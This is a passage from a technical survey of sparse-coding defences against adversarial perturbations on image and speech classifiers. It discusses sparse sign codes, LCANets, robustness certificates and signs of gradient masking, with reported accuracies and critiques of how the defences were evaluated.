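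Unlike a backdoor, a small adversarial perturbation leaves the encoder sound. An image changed by 8/255 usually still shows its original object clearly, so a purifier that works on pixels has the information it needs to restore the right class, and the accuracies in this section show that purifiers often do. Trusted encoders may also help less against perturbations than against backdoors. A backdoor affects only the encoder that the attacker trained, but every encoder receives the perturbed image, so an attacker could design the perturbation to fool all of them at once.

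## Sparse codes with a decoder that does not reconstruct the input

Most of the purifiers described so far return something close to a natural image, which classification doesn't strictly need. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reduces each image to a sparse code recording little more than signs. A decoder then turns the code into an array the size of the original image. The decoder and classifier learn together from labels, so the decoder's output doesn't have to resemble the input.

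The system has features of both main designs. The classifier receives an image-sized input, as in reconstruct-then-classify, but the decoder and classifier together are effectively one longer network that takes a sparse code as input. Bakiskan and colleagues restored the image size so that they could use a standard classifier and compare two ways of training the decoder. They trained every part on clean images only.

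### From a patch to a few signs

The encoder uses a dictionary of 500 atoms, learned from CIFAR-10 images with the usual sparse coding objective. Each patch is 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 numbers, so there are about ten times as many atoms as dimensions. Neighbouring patches overlap by half and form a 15-by-15 grid. The encoder treats each patch as follows:

1. Project the patch onto all 500 atoms.
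2. Keep the $T$ projections with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. $T$ is 50.
3. Drop each of the kept projections at random with a probability of 95%, which leaves 2.5 on average.
4. Replace each remaining projection $a_i$ with

$$\hat a_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\,\|d_i\|_1 & \text{if } |a_i| \ge \beta\epsilon\|d_i\|_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the $\ell_\infty$ budget that the defence is designed for, and $\beta$ is 3. The factor $\|d_i\|_1$ is fixed for each atom, so an entry can take only three values. On average, at most about 560 of an image's 112,500 entries are non-zero.

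The random dropping continues at test time, unlike ordinary dropout, which networks use only in training. The system therefore codes each image ten times and averages the classifier's probabilities, which raised clean accuracy by up to five points.

The encoder ranks the projections instead of solving the sparse coding problem that produced the dictionary. Similar atoms therefore don't inhibit each other as they do in LCA, and two nearly identical atoms can both make the top 50. This redundancy would be wasteful for reconstructing a patch, but ranking is much faster than an iterative method. Bakiskan and colleagues chose a large dictionary because a typical patch matches some of its atoms strongly, while the first-layer filters of an ordinary network mostly give responses near zero. The encoder can then discard most of the projections and still keep strong ones.

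### Why an attacker cannot flip a sign

Earlier sparse purifiers let through perturbations that changed the value of a coefficient the code kept. *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bakiskan, 2022) describes such a perturbation as riding on top of the signal. Keeping only the coefficient's sign removes it. In the earlier four-pixel example, an attack raised the brightness projection from 3 to 3.2, and soft thresholding preserved the difference. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, the threshold for that atom is 0.6, so both projections become 2 and the perturbation disappears. But an image a third as bright has a projection of 1, which also becomes 2, so the code loses real information too.

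An attack within the budget cannot flip the sign of a non-zero entry when $\beta > 1$. The attack changes a projection by at most $\epsilon\|d\|_1$, and a non-zero entry comes from a projection whose magnitude is at least $\beta$ times that bound. After the attack, the projection therefore keeps its sign and has magnitude at least $(\beta - 1)\epsilon\|d\|_1$. The attacker can still delete an entry or insert a new one.

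Any $\beta$ above one half prevents flips, because flipping an entry means moving its projection across the whole gap between the positive and negative thresholds, which is $2\beta\epsilon\|d\|_1$ wide. A larger $\beta$ mainly makes insertions harder. With $\beta = 3$, an attacker can push a projection over its threshold only if it is already at least two thirds of that threshold.

For an atom spread evenly over the 48 numbers, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the projection by up to 0.22. The threshold is 0.65, so the attacker can push a clean projection across it only if that projection is between 0.43 and 0.87, a range Bakiskan calls a danger zone.

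An attacker can also change the code through the ranking, by raising a weak projection enough to bring it into the top 50 and push another one out. The random dropping is meant to limit the damage, since an inserted atom has only a 5% chance of remaining and the decoder has learned to cope with missing entries. But if an attacker inserts ten atoms in a patch, at least one remains about 40% of the time.

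The same group had already tried quantisation with a small set of filters, trained so that responses to clean images formed three separate clusters. If no response lies in a danger zone, quantisation removes every perturbation within the budget. The separation was never perfect, even on handwritten digits, where accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 was 70.8%, compared with 86.7% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 most responses stayed in the danger zones, so the group turned to a large dictionary.

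### A transfer attack that beat the direct one

Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the full system directly using PGD with 20 steps, averaging the gradient over 40 random draws at each step. They used the actual derivative of every part except the quantiser, which they tried approximating with both the identity function and a smooth curve. They also transferred attacks from other models. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

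| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06% |
| Direct, identity in place of the quantiser | 63.72% |
| Direct, smooth curve in place of the quantiser | 61.28% |
| Transferred from an adversarially trained classifier with no purifier | 57.76% |
| Transferred from a copy whose decoder reconstructs the image | 39.53% |

For comparison, they trained the same type of classifier with three forms of adversarial training and measured robust accuracies of 42.05% to 45.79%. The new defence's accuracy was at least 15 points higher than all three under the direct attack, but lower than all three under the strongest transfer attack.

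The attack from the adversarially trained classifier was made without using the purifier, yet it did more damage than an attack with full knowledge of the system. This is a common sign of gradient masking. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) used the same kind of comparison to identify masking in SODEF and another defence.

For the strongest attack, Bakiskan and colleagues built a copy of the defence with the same dictionary but a new decoder, trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original image. They then trained a new classifier on the reconstructed images. Because the copy's output resembled its input, they could treat its autoencoder as the identity function on the backward pass. The most effective copy also left out the quantiser. When they used the same approximation on the original system, whose decoder doesn't reconstruct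 the input, accuracy fell only from 80.06% to 79.48%.

They suggest that the transferred attack was stronger because a copy of the image gives the attacker better guidance about which atoms to change. To check this, they estimated the share of patches whose code would contain at least one atom absent from the clean code. This share was higher under the transferred attack than under the direct one.

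Their own results also suggest that the gradient through the encoder was a large part of the problem. When they attacked a full system with a reconstructing decoder, its accuracy was 65.83% if the attack differentiated through the encoder and 30.01% if it used the identity instead. The network was the same, so the 36-point difference came entirely from how the attack computed its gradient. The reconstructing decoder helped the attacker by allowing a much better approximation of the gradient.

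The direct gradient may be flawed because it passes only through atoms the code currently uses, so it carries no information about which other atoms an attacker could insert. But when the group later let gradients through twice as many atoms, in a version without random dropping, the attack improved in some settings and got worse in others, so missing atoms are probably not the whole explanation.

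### What each step contributes

Bakiskan and colleagues removed one step of the encoder at a time, retrained the decoder and classifier, and attacked each version again. The direct attack in this table uses the smooth curve wherever there is a quantiser.

| Encoder | Clean | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
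| Without the sign quantiser | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without keeping only the top 50 | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

The version without random dropping is a clear case of gradient masking. The direct attack lowered its accuracy by only a third of a point, to 76.61%. That is higher than the robust accuracy of the best model Bunzel found on RobustBench, even though this network is small and was never trained on attacked images. Removing the randomness should also have made the attack easier, because the attacker no longer had to average over random draws. The transferred attack reduced accuracy to 34.68%, lower than for the complete system. This version therefore lost 42 points between the two attacks, whereas *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model shouldn't lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger.

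Selecting the largest projections may be partly responsible. Tramèr and colleagues examined k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network. Small changes to the input change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes useless. In the complete encoder, averaging over 40 random draws may smooth out some such jumps. Gradients can also be masked without jumps. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that models with a fully differentiable front end kept 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks could break them completely.

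The sign quantiser also appears much more effective under the direct attack than it is. Adding it raised accuracy from 38.48% to 61.28% under that attack, but by less than two points under the transferred attack. Without the quantiser, the two attacks gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the gradient was informative. Most of the quantiser's apparent benefit came from masking the gradient. The sign guarantee is correct, but an attacker can apparently do almost as much harm by inserting and deleting entries as by changing their values.

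Limiting the number of atoms made the most difference. Without the top-50 rule, the lowest accuracy fell from 39.53% to 23.35%, and clean accuracy fell by 14 points. Random dropping raised the lowest accuracy by about five points, but only when $T$ was 50. Keeping one atom per patch and dropping none gave 81.48% clean accuracy and 39.42% under the transferred attack, almost the same as the complete system. Keeping five atoms and dropping half of them gave 85.26% and 38.63%, which is arguably better than the complete system because clean accuracy is five points higher and accuracy under attack is only one point lower.

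Sparsity alone isn't enough to stop the attack. The group also tested an autoencoder that kept 50 of 500 channels but learned its filters from labels, like an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 91.33% on clean inputs and 0.06% under the direct attack. An ordinary classifier with random dropping in its first layer did no better.

### Training the decoder on labels or on pixels

The decoder trained on labels and the one trained to reconstruct the input had almost the same clean accuracy, 80.06% and 80.03%. Their lowest accuracies under attack were 39.53% and 30.01%. For the version that keeps one atom per patch with no randomness, the difference was larger, 39.42% compared with 19.64%.

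A decoder trained on labels can ignore atoms that are of little use for predicting the class, whereas a decoder trained to reconstruct the input must reproduce whatever affects the pixels, including patterns that an attacker has inserted. Reconstruction from so little information was also difficult, and the rebuilt images were noticeably blurred.

But the reconstructing system faced a better attack. The identity shortcut worked on it directly, whereas perturbations for the label-trained system were made on a copy with different weights and then transferred, which usually weakens them. Part of the difference of nearly ten points may therefore exist only because nobody had a good direct attack on the label-trained decoder.

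When Bakiskan and colleagues increased the transferred attack from 20 steps to 100, accuracy fell from 39.53% to 38.93%. More random draws or ten restarts had even less effect. They otherwise kept the attack smaller because one backward pass through their system took 5.4 times as much computation as one through the adversarially trained classifiers.

They also tested the system on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using images of 160 by 160 pixels and a larger dictionary. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the system kept 65.45% accuracy, compared with 59.46% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Clean accuracy was 79% to 81% for all three. Bakiskan attributes the lead to the larger images, in which each patch covers a smaller part of the image, so patches vary less and a sparse code describes them better. Having only 9,469 training images may also have hurt the adversarially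 trained networks. The lead is less certain than the CIFAR-10 results because the attacks used only 20 steps and one starting point.

### The version without randomness

In 2021, Bakiskan and colleagues published a simpler version that keeps the top 15 projections without random dropping. They attacked it directly with 40 steps of PGD from 100 random starting points, passing gradients through the top 30 projections. The table compares it with two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training whose loss balances clean and robust accuracy.

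| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | $\ell_2$, budget 0.6 | $\ell_1$, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse signs, top 15 | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The sparse system had the best clean accuracy of the three defences but the worst accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which the adversarially trained networks were trained to resist. Using a different loss in the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowered TRADES's accuracy to 42.87% but left the sparse system's unchanged, so the real gap between them is probably closer to five points than eight.

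The lead against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks is much larger. Bakiskan and colleagues attribute this to the code, in which any kind of perturbation has the same effect of turning signs into zeros and zeros into signs. But the guarantee against flipped signs doesn't cover these attacks. An $\ell_1$ attacker could use the whole budget of 30 on one patch and change each of its 48 numbers by 0.625, about 20 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. That could easily flip signs within the patch, but it would leave most of the image unchanged. The adversarially trained networks were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the comparison doesn't include a network trained against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks.

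All of these robust accuracies may still overstate the sparse system's robustness. Its accuracy was 57.13% after 1,000 steps from one starting point, 46.89% with 40 steps from each of ten starting points, and 38.43% with 100 starting points. Passing gradients through more atoms then lowered it to 37.33%. Unlike in Mądry and colleagues' tests, the starting point matters a great deal here, and nothing in the results suggests that 100 are enough. Counting an image as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every attack would probably lower the accuracy further.

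The choice of 15 atoms may also have made the result look better than it should. Keeping 20 atoms gave the same clean accuracy, but one attack reduced that version's accuracy to 32.63%. It's hard to see why five more atoms would make the system so much weaker, and the attacks may have worked better on some versions than on others.

The later tests also cast doubt on the 2020 results. Both papers tested a version that kept one atom per patch and dropped nothing, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same in each. In 2020, its accuracy was 65.82% under the direct attack and 39.42% under the transferred attack. In 2021, a direct attack from 100 starting points reduced it to 34.89%. The transferred attack was therefore not the strongest one against that version, and the complete 2020 system's accuracy of 39.53% could well fall too under a stronger attack.

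All of these results come from the group that designed the defence, and there appears to be no published independent test of either version. To its credit, the group found and reported the attack that removed most of the defence's advantage, and Bakiskan concedes that the defences approach but do not exceed the robustness of adversarial training. The closest outside evidence is for a different design, in which the network takes as input a sparse code that still contains the size of each weight. In *LCANets*, Teti et al. (2022) attacked such networks with full knowledge of the sparse coding layer and found that the layer was not very robust.

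## Classifiers that read the sparse code directly

In the networks that Teti et al. attacked, a sparse coding layer replaces the classifier's first layer and passes its code directly to the next layer, with no decoder to rebuild the image. An ordinary first layer compares each patch of the image with a set of filters and passes on the responses. A sparse coding layer makes the same comparisons, but its atoms then compete to represent the image, and most end up with a weight of zero.

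The idea began as a way to train object detectors with fewer labelled images. In *Sparse Coding on Stereo Video for Object Detection*, Lundquist, Mitchell and Kenyon (2017) replaced a convolutional layer that learns from labels with a sparse coding layer that learns from unlabelled stereo video. Garrett Kenyon, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, later co-wrote several papers on whether such layers also resist attacks.

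### A face-recognition test with transferred attacks

*Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) uses a model with several layers of sparse codes, in which each layer reconstructs the one below it and sends feedback down. The model had learned from photographs of faces paired with pictures of the person's printed name. One unit in its top layer responded strongly to the actress Halle Berry, so the task was to decide whether a 64-by-64-pixel photograph showed her.

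A linear classifier predicted the answer from the top layer's code. It gave that one unit almost twice the weight of the next strongest indicator. A threshold on the unit alone was right nearly 85% of the time.

The test set had 150 held-out photographs, half of them showing Berry. Springer and colleagues attacked DenseNet121, an ordinary convolutional network, with repeated steps of FGSM and tested the other models on the resulting images. Four other convolutional networks did much worse on the attacked images than on clean ones or on images with similar amounts of random noise, while the sparse classifier's accuracy barely changed.

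They also measured how far each kind of alteration moved the activations in the layer just before a model's output, relative to how much those activations normally vary.

| Model | Transferred attack | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| VGG16 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Deep sparse code | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

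The sparse code changed least, which Springer and colleagues take as evidence that the feedback keeps it stable. But the average size of the change is a poor predictor of accuracy, because it shows little about whether the change favours the wrong answer. InceptionV3's activations changed by the same small amount under noise and under attack, and only the attack greatly reduced its accuracy.

The choice of source model also favoured the sparse classifier. DenseNet121 and the other four networks all started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they probably shared many weaknesses, while the sparse model differed in both structure and training. Springer and colleagues did not attack the sparse model directly, although the unit that responds to Berry would have been an obvious target.

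### How inhibition shapes a neuron's response

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give a geometric reason to expect some robustness from LCA, the sparse coding algorithm in which active atoms inhibit similar ones. They consider the set of images that produce the same response in one neuron, which they call an iso-response surface.

An ordinary neuron's surface of constant response is flat because the response depends only on the projection $d^\top x$, so a change at right angles to the neuron's atom $d$ has no effect. Under LCA, such a change usually matches some other atom, which inhibits the first if it becomes active. The image would then have to contain more of the first atom to keep the first neuron's response the same, so the surface curves away from the origin.

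For example, with the earlier pair of atoms, whose overlap is 0.9, an image equal to the first atom gives weights of 0.9 and 0 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. If a perturbation of length 0.1 is added at right angles to the first atom, on the side of the second, LCA changes the weights to 0.74 and 0.18. An ordinary neuron with the first atom as its filter and the same threshold would still respond with 0.9.

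Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature for 100 neurons, each in 600 two-dimensional slices of the space of images. The surfaces curved outward in nearly all of the slices, and more strongly when the dictionary had more atoms. The LCA neurons were also more selective than linear neurons with identical weights, since fewer of 100,000 natural image patches produced at least half of the maximum response.

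The curvature affects attacks because the gradient is perpendicular to the iso-response surface. An attack excites an ordinary neuron by adding more of the neuron's atom to the existing image, but to excite an LCA neuron it has to move the image towards the atom, which includes removing content that activates competing atoms. Since the atoms resemble parts of real images, Paiton and colleagues predicted that successful perturbations would be larger and would look more like the attacker's chosen class.

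They tested this on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They compared networks that had an LCA layer followed by a one- or two-layer classifier with networks that had an ordinary first layer, the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. Each attack targeted a random wrong label and followed the gradient until the network gave that label 90% confidence, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

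In all but one comparison between two-layer networks, the attack changed the image more when the network had an LCA layer. The attacked digits often looked like the target class. For example, a 1 that the network labelled 3 had gained visible parts of a 3. The LCA layer's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 it was unclear whether the perturbations had become more meaningful. Paiton and colleagues had expected a weaker effect in these cases, because their argument concerns an attack on a single neuron, while a deeper classifier can respond to many combinations of neurons.

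The attack stopped at a confidence level and did not then search for a smaller perturbation, so the distances are not the smallest that would work. If gradients through LCA lead the attack along a less direct route, part of the extra distance would come from the attack.

The two-atom example also shows a drawback of inhibition. The perturbation of length 0.1 changed the two LCA weights by a total of 0.34, but it would have changed the responses of two ordinary neurons with the same atoms by only 0.04. A classifier that reads the code has to be robust to that larger change.

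### LCANets

Teti et al. carried out the central test of this design in 2022. In a presentation of the work, they point out that in earlier tests, attackers knew little or nothing about the sparse coding layer, and most of the defenses rebuilt the image before classifying it. Their networks, called LCANets, have an LCA layer at the front of a standard convolutional network such as ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. The LCA layer learns its atoms without supervision, and the later layers learn from labels.

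LCANets were compared with ordinary ResNets, adversarially trained ResNets and VOneNets. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced VOneNets in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*. The fixed first stage of a VOneNet imitates the primate primary visual cortex, including its random variation. VOneNets beat their underlying networks by 18% on a combined benchmark of white-box attacks and image corruptions. But the fixed stage depends on decades of measurements from animals and leaves out competition between neurons, which LCA includes.

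LCANets were tested on images from CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies with corruptions such as noise and blur. They were also tested on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, two collections of short video clips of people performing actions. LCANets were about as accurate as standard networks on clean inputs and significantly more accurate on corrupted images.

Teti et al. then attacked networks trained on UCF-101. LCANets were competitive with the other networks under a black-box attack that estimated a gradient from the networks' outputs. But they were not robust to a PGD attack with full knowledge of the network, including the LCA layer, contrary to earlier hypotheses about sparse coding layers.

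Teti et al. describe these as the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. The restriction to convolutional networks matters because Paiton and colleagues had already followed gradients through LCA in networks without convolutions.

An LCA layer poses no special obstacle to such an attack. Once it has settled, let $D_S$ be the atoms with non-zero weights and $a_S$ their weights. Then

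$$a_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\big(D_S^\top x - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(a_S)\big)$$

As long as the same atoms stay active, the code is a linear function of the image, and its derivative is $(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top$. An attacker can use this formula or, more slowly, backpropagate through LCA's hundreds of iterations.

White-box PGD did more damage to LCANets than the black-box attack, as expected when the gradient is informative. Damaging perturbations therefore exist, and LCANets seem to have done better against the black-box attack because it was less effective at finding them.

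### Adding a sparse layer to an adversarially trained network

Teti et al. had more success when they combined the two approaches. On CIFAR-10, putting an LCA layer before an adversarially trained network significantly increased the network's robustness to corruptions and attacks. They propose the layer as an add-on front end for such networks.

A later case gives some reason for caution about gains like this. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network with an extra step, MeanSparse, that makes the network's internal features sparser. MeanSparse doesn't act on a code of the image, but it too adds sparsity to an adversarially trained model. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest figure Bunzel found. A stronger attack that used BPDA to get past the extra step lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below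 the original network's accuracy.

That shows that an added sparse step can weaken an attack without making the network more robust, even when the underlying network is strong, but it doesn't show that the gain from LCA would disappear too. A useful check would be to compute an attack on the network without its LCA layer and transfer it to the full network, or to attack the full network using a substitute derivative for LCA.

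### Several sparse layers

*LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse coding in more than one layer of a network that recognises three spoken words, "yes", "no" and "stop". The network's input is a set of numbers that summarise how the strength of different frequencies changes over time. The attacks altered these numbers rather than the recording, so the perturbations may not correspond to playable sounds.

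The basic network had two convolutional layers. An LCANet replaced the first with an LCA layer. An LCANet++ replaced both with LCA layers and added a normalisation layer between them to stop the code from becoming too sparse. The table gives accuracy at two $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which are in the units of the input features.

| Network | Clean | Random noise, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 |
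|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 86.4% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| LCANet | 93.9% | 93.8% | 26.1% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| LCANet++ | 95.0% | 94.3% | 67.9% | 58.8% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

Consistent with the pattern Teti et al. found, random noise at the smaller level lowered the LCANet's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while PGD reduced it to 2.8%. The LCANet was much less robust than the ordinary network at this budget, so the sparse layer made the attack easier.

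The LCANet++ looks far more robust, but its results show signs of gradient masking. Tripling the perturbation budget lowered its accuracy under PGD by only about two points. At the larger budget, its accuracy was 56.7% under PGD but 41.4% under FGSM. The FGSM perturbations were also available to PGD, so 56.7% must be too high. The true figure is at most 41.4%, not far above the 33% that guessing would achieve if the three words were equally common.

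The black-box test doesn't show which network is robust, because the attack did no more harm than random noise to any of them. The attacker trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, attacked the substitute and applied the resulting perturbations to the target. At a budget of 0.05, these perturbations left the LCANet++ with 90.5% accuracy, and random noise left it with 90.0%. They hardly affected the ordinary network either, which kept 86.0%.

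The extra sparse layer helped a little against ordinary background noise. With the loudest noise in the test, accuracy was 69.2% for the ordinary network, 76.0% for the LCANet and 76.8% for the LCANet++. In a larger network, ResNet-18, the sparse layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### A certificate for a linear classifier

These results all depend on how good the attacks were. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size, called the radius, can change the label of a given input. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) derives a certificate for a linear classifier that reads a sparse code. The code $a$ exactly minimizes the usual objective with an $\ell_1$ penalty, and every atom has length 1.

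The proof first has to limit which atoms can enter the code. For each atom $d_i$, define

$$g_i = \lambda - |d_i^\top (x - Da)|$$

The difference $x - Da$ is the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. The value $g_i$ is zero for every atom in the code. For an atom outside the code, $g_i$ measures how much more closely the atom would have to match the unexplained part before it could enter the code. The encoder gap $\tau_s(x)$ is the $(s+1)$th smallest $g_i$, so all but $s$ of the atoms are at least this far from entering.

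The proof also has to limit how much the weights can change. A number $\eta_s$ between 0 and 1 describes how far any group of $s$ atoms is from being orthogonal. It is the smallest value for which

$$(1-\eta_s)\|a\|_2^2 \le \|Da\|_2^2 \le (1+\eta_s)\|a\|_2^2$$

for every code with $s$ non-zero weights. If $\eta_s$ is close to 1, some large change in the weights produces almost no change in the image, so a small change in the image could cause a large change in the weights.

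Sulam and colleagues prove that if a perturbation has $\ell_2$ length $\nu$ and the encoder gap is greater than $2\nu$, the code moves by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. Let $\rho$ be the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest, and let $c$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. A change in the code can then reduce the margin by at most $c$ times its length. The label is therefore safe as long as

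$$\nu \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\; \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c}\right\}$$

Similar atoms reduce this radius, as the pair with an overlap of 0.9 shows. If the image equals the first atom and $\lambda = 0.1$, the unexplained part has a projection of 0.09 on the second atom. The encoder gap for $s = 1$ is then only 0.01, and the certificate covers perturbations no longer than 0.005. With orthogonal atoms, the gap would be 0.1 and the limit 0.05. The certificate is conservative here, since it takes a perturbation of about 0.023 to bring the second atom into the code. Setting $s = 2$ removes the limit set by the gap, but $\eta_2$ is then 0.9, which cuts the second limit to less than a third of its value for orthogonal atoms.

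Nobody can compute $\eta_s$ efficiently for a large dictionary in general, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with easily computed upper bounds. The simplest is $(s-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms. Their artificial dictionary had a coherence of 0.054, so this bound stays below 1 for up to 19 atoms. With a coherence of 0.5, it reaches 1 at three atoms and the certificate gives no guarantee.

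### How large the radius is

The encoder gap can't exceed $\lambda$, so the radius can't exceed $\lambda/2$. Raising $\lambda$ allows a larger radius but makes the code cruder, which lowers accuracy.

Sulam and colleagues trained a model with 256 atoms on handwritten digits, using labels and a penalty that discourages atoms from overlapping. With $\lambda$ at 0.2 and 0.3, the largest possible radii were 0.10 and 0.15. The theory assumes that images have length at most 1. If a typical digit has been rescaled to that length, a radius of 0.15 corresponds to changing every pixel by about 0.05 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, whereas attacks on digits commonly allow changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

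The certificate does no better on CIFAR-10. Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps with values of $\lambda$ up to 0.10, which would allow a radius of at most 0.05. In D3's tests, an attack 0.06 times as long as the image corresponded to changing every value by about 8/255, the usual attack size on CIFAR-10. That attack would therefore be slightly too large for the certificate even if the classifier had a wide margin.

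The model correctly classified and certified a similar share of 200 test digits to randomised smoothing, a well-known alternative that classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the most common answer. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs heavy computation and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, 0.01% in this comparison. The sparse coding certificate takes little computation and has no such chance of being wrong.

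Sulam and colleagues also prove that robustness on the training images carries over to new images if there are enough training images and the encoder gap on them is more than twice the attacker's budget. The theorem again requires the sparse code to be stable, so it has the same difficulty with similar atoms.

### Stability theorems for basis pursuit

A related group of theorems concerns whether a sparse coder still finds the right atoms after an attack. They cover basis pursuit in the form that minimises the reconstruction error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty, and they apply when the clean image is exactly a weighted sum of a few atoms.

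Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, prove a general version that also covers penalties on groups of atoms. For the ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty, it has two main conditions:

- Among the atoms that overlap with any given atom, at most $\frac{1}{3}(1 + 1/\mu)$ are active.
- The penalty $\lambda$ is at least $3\|e\|_L$, where $\|e\|_L$ is the greatest $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation within the area that one atom covers.

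If the active atoms are also linearly independent, the code of the attacked image contains only atoms that were in the code of the clean image. With $\lambda = 3\|e\|_L$, every weight is within $6\|e\|_L$ of its true value, and the coder keeps every atom whose true weight is larger than $6\|e\|_L$. An earlier theorem had the constants 4 and 7.5 in place of 3 and 6.

The first condition is very strict. With a coherence of 0.054, it allows six active atoms among those that overlap, and with 0.5 it allows one. With 0.9 it allows none, so the theorem would apply only to a blank image.

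The second condition is difficult to meet at ordinary perturbation sizes. If each atom covers an 8-by-8 greyscale patch and the attacker changes every pixel by 8/255, $\|e\|_L$ is about 0.25. The penalty must then be at least 0.75, and the theorem guarantees each weight only to within 1.5. By comparison, a plain patch of medium grey has a length of only 4, and the patterns that distinguish one object from another usually have smaller weights than overall brightness.

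Szeghy and colleagues also ran experiments with 20 steps of FGSM on digits and artificial data, and say that these experiments fall outside the theory. Each artificial input combined 32 of 300 atoms in 100 dimensions. The coherence of 300 atoms in 100 dimensions is at least about 0.08, so the theorem would allow only six active atoms, even with the most generous choice of constants.

Among the tested fast networks that approximate the sparse coder, a type of transformer did best. But the attacks were computed on the sparse coder and transferred to these networks, so the results don't show how the networks would respond to direct attacks.

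Another way to try to lower the coherence is to change the network's design. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) treats the weights of all layers as one large dictionary. Adding layers with denser connections between them reduces the lowest coherence this dictionary could have. But a lower minimum doesn't guarantee that training will find weights that come close to it.

### Sparse principal components

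Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use sparse principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA replaces an image $x$ with a shorter list $z = Wx$, where each row of $W$ is a direction in which the training images vary a lot. Most rows have nonzero weights on nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA forces many entries of $W$ to zero, so each entry of $z$ depends on only some of the pixels. The list $z$ usually has few zeros, so it isn't a sparse code like those in the other methods here.

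Suppose a linear classifier with weights $u$ and constant $b$ reads $z$ and chooses between two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Its margin is $m(x) = y(u^\top Wx + b)$. The exact radii for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks are

$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \epsilon_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2}$$

These results follow from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums, since the projection and the classifier together form one linear classifier with weights $W^\top u$. They hold for any $W$, whereas the certificates for sparse codes require its rows to be nearly orthogonal.

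Sparsity can help against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A row of length 1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of 8 if it is spread evenly over 64 pixels, but only 2 if it is spread evenly over four. With the same margin, a classifier that used only the four-pixel component would have four times the radius. But the margin may also shrink, because a component that depends on only four pixels may distinguish the classes less well.

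Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also increases the $\ell_2$ radius, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Each row has length 1 in both methods. The rows of ordinary PCA are also orthogonal, which already gives the best possible general bound on $\|W^\top u\|_2$ for a given $u$. Any advantage against $\ell_2$ attacks would have to come from the margin or from the particular weights the classifier learns.

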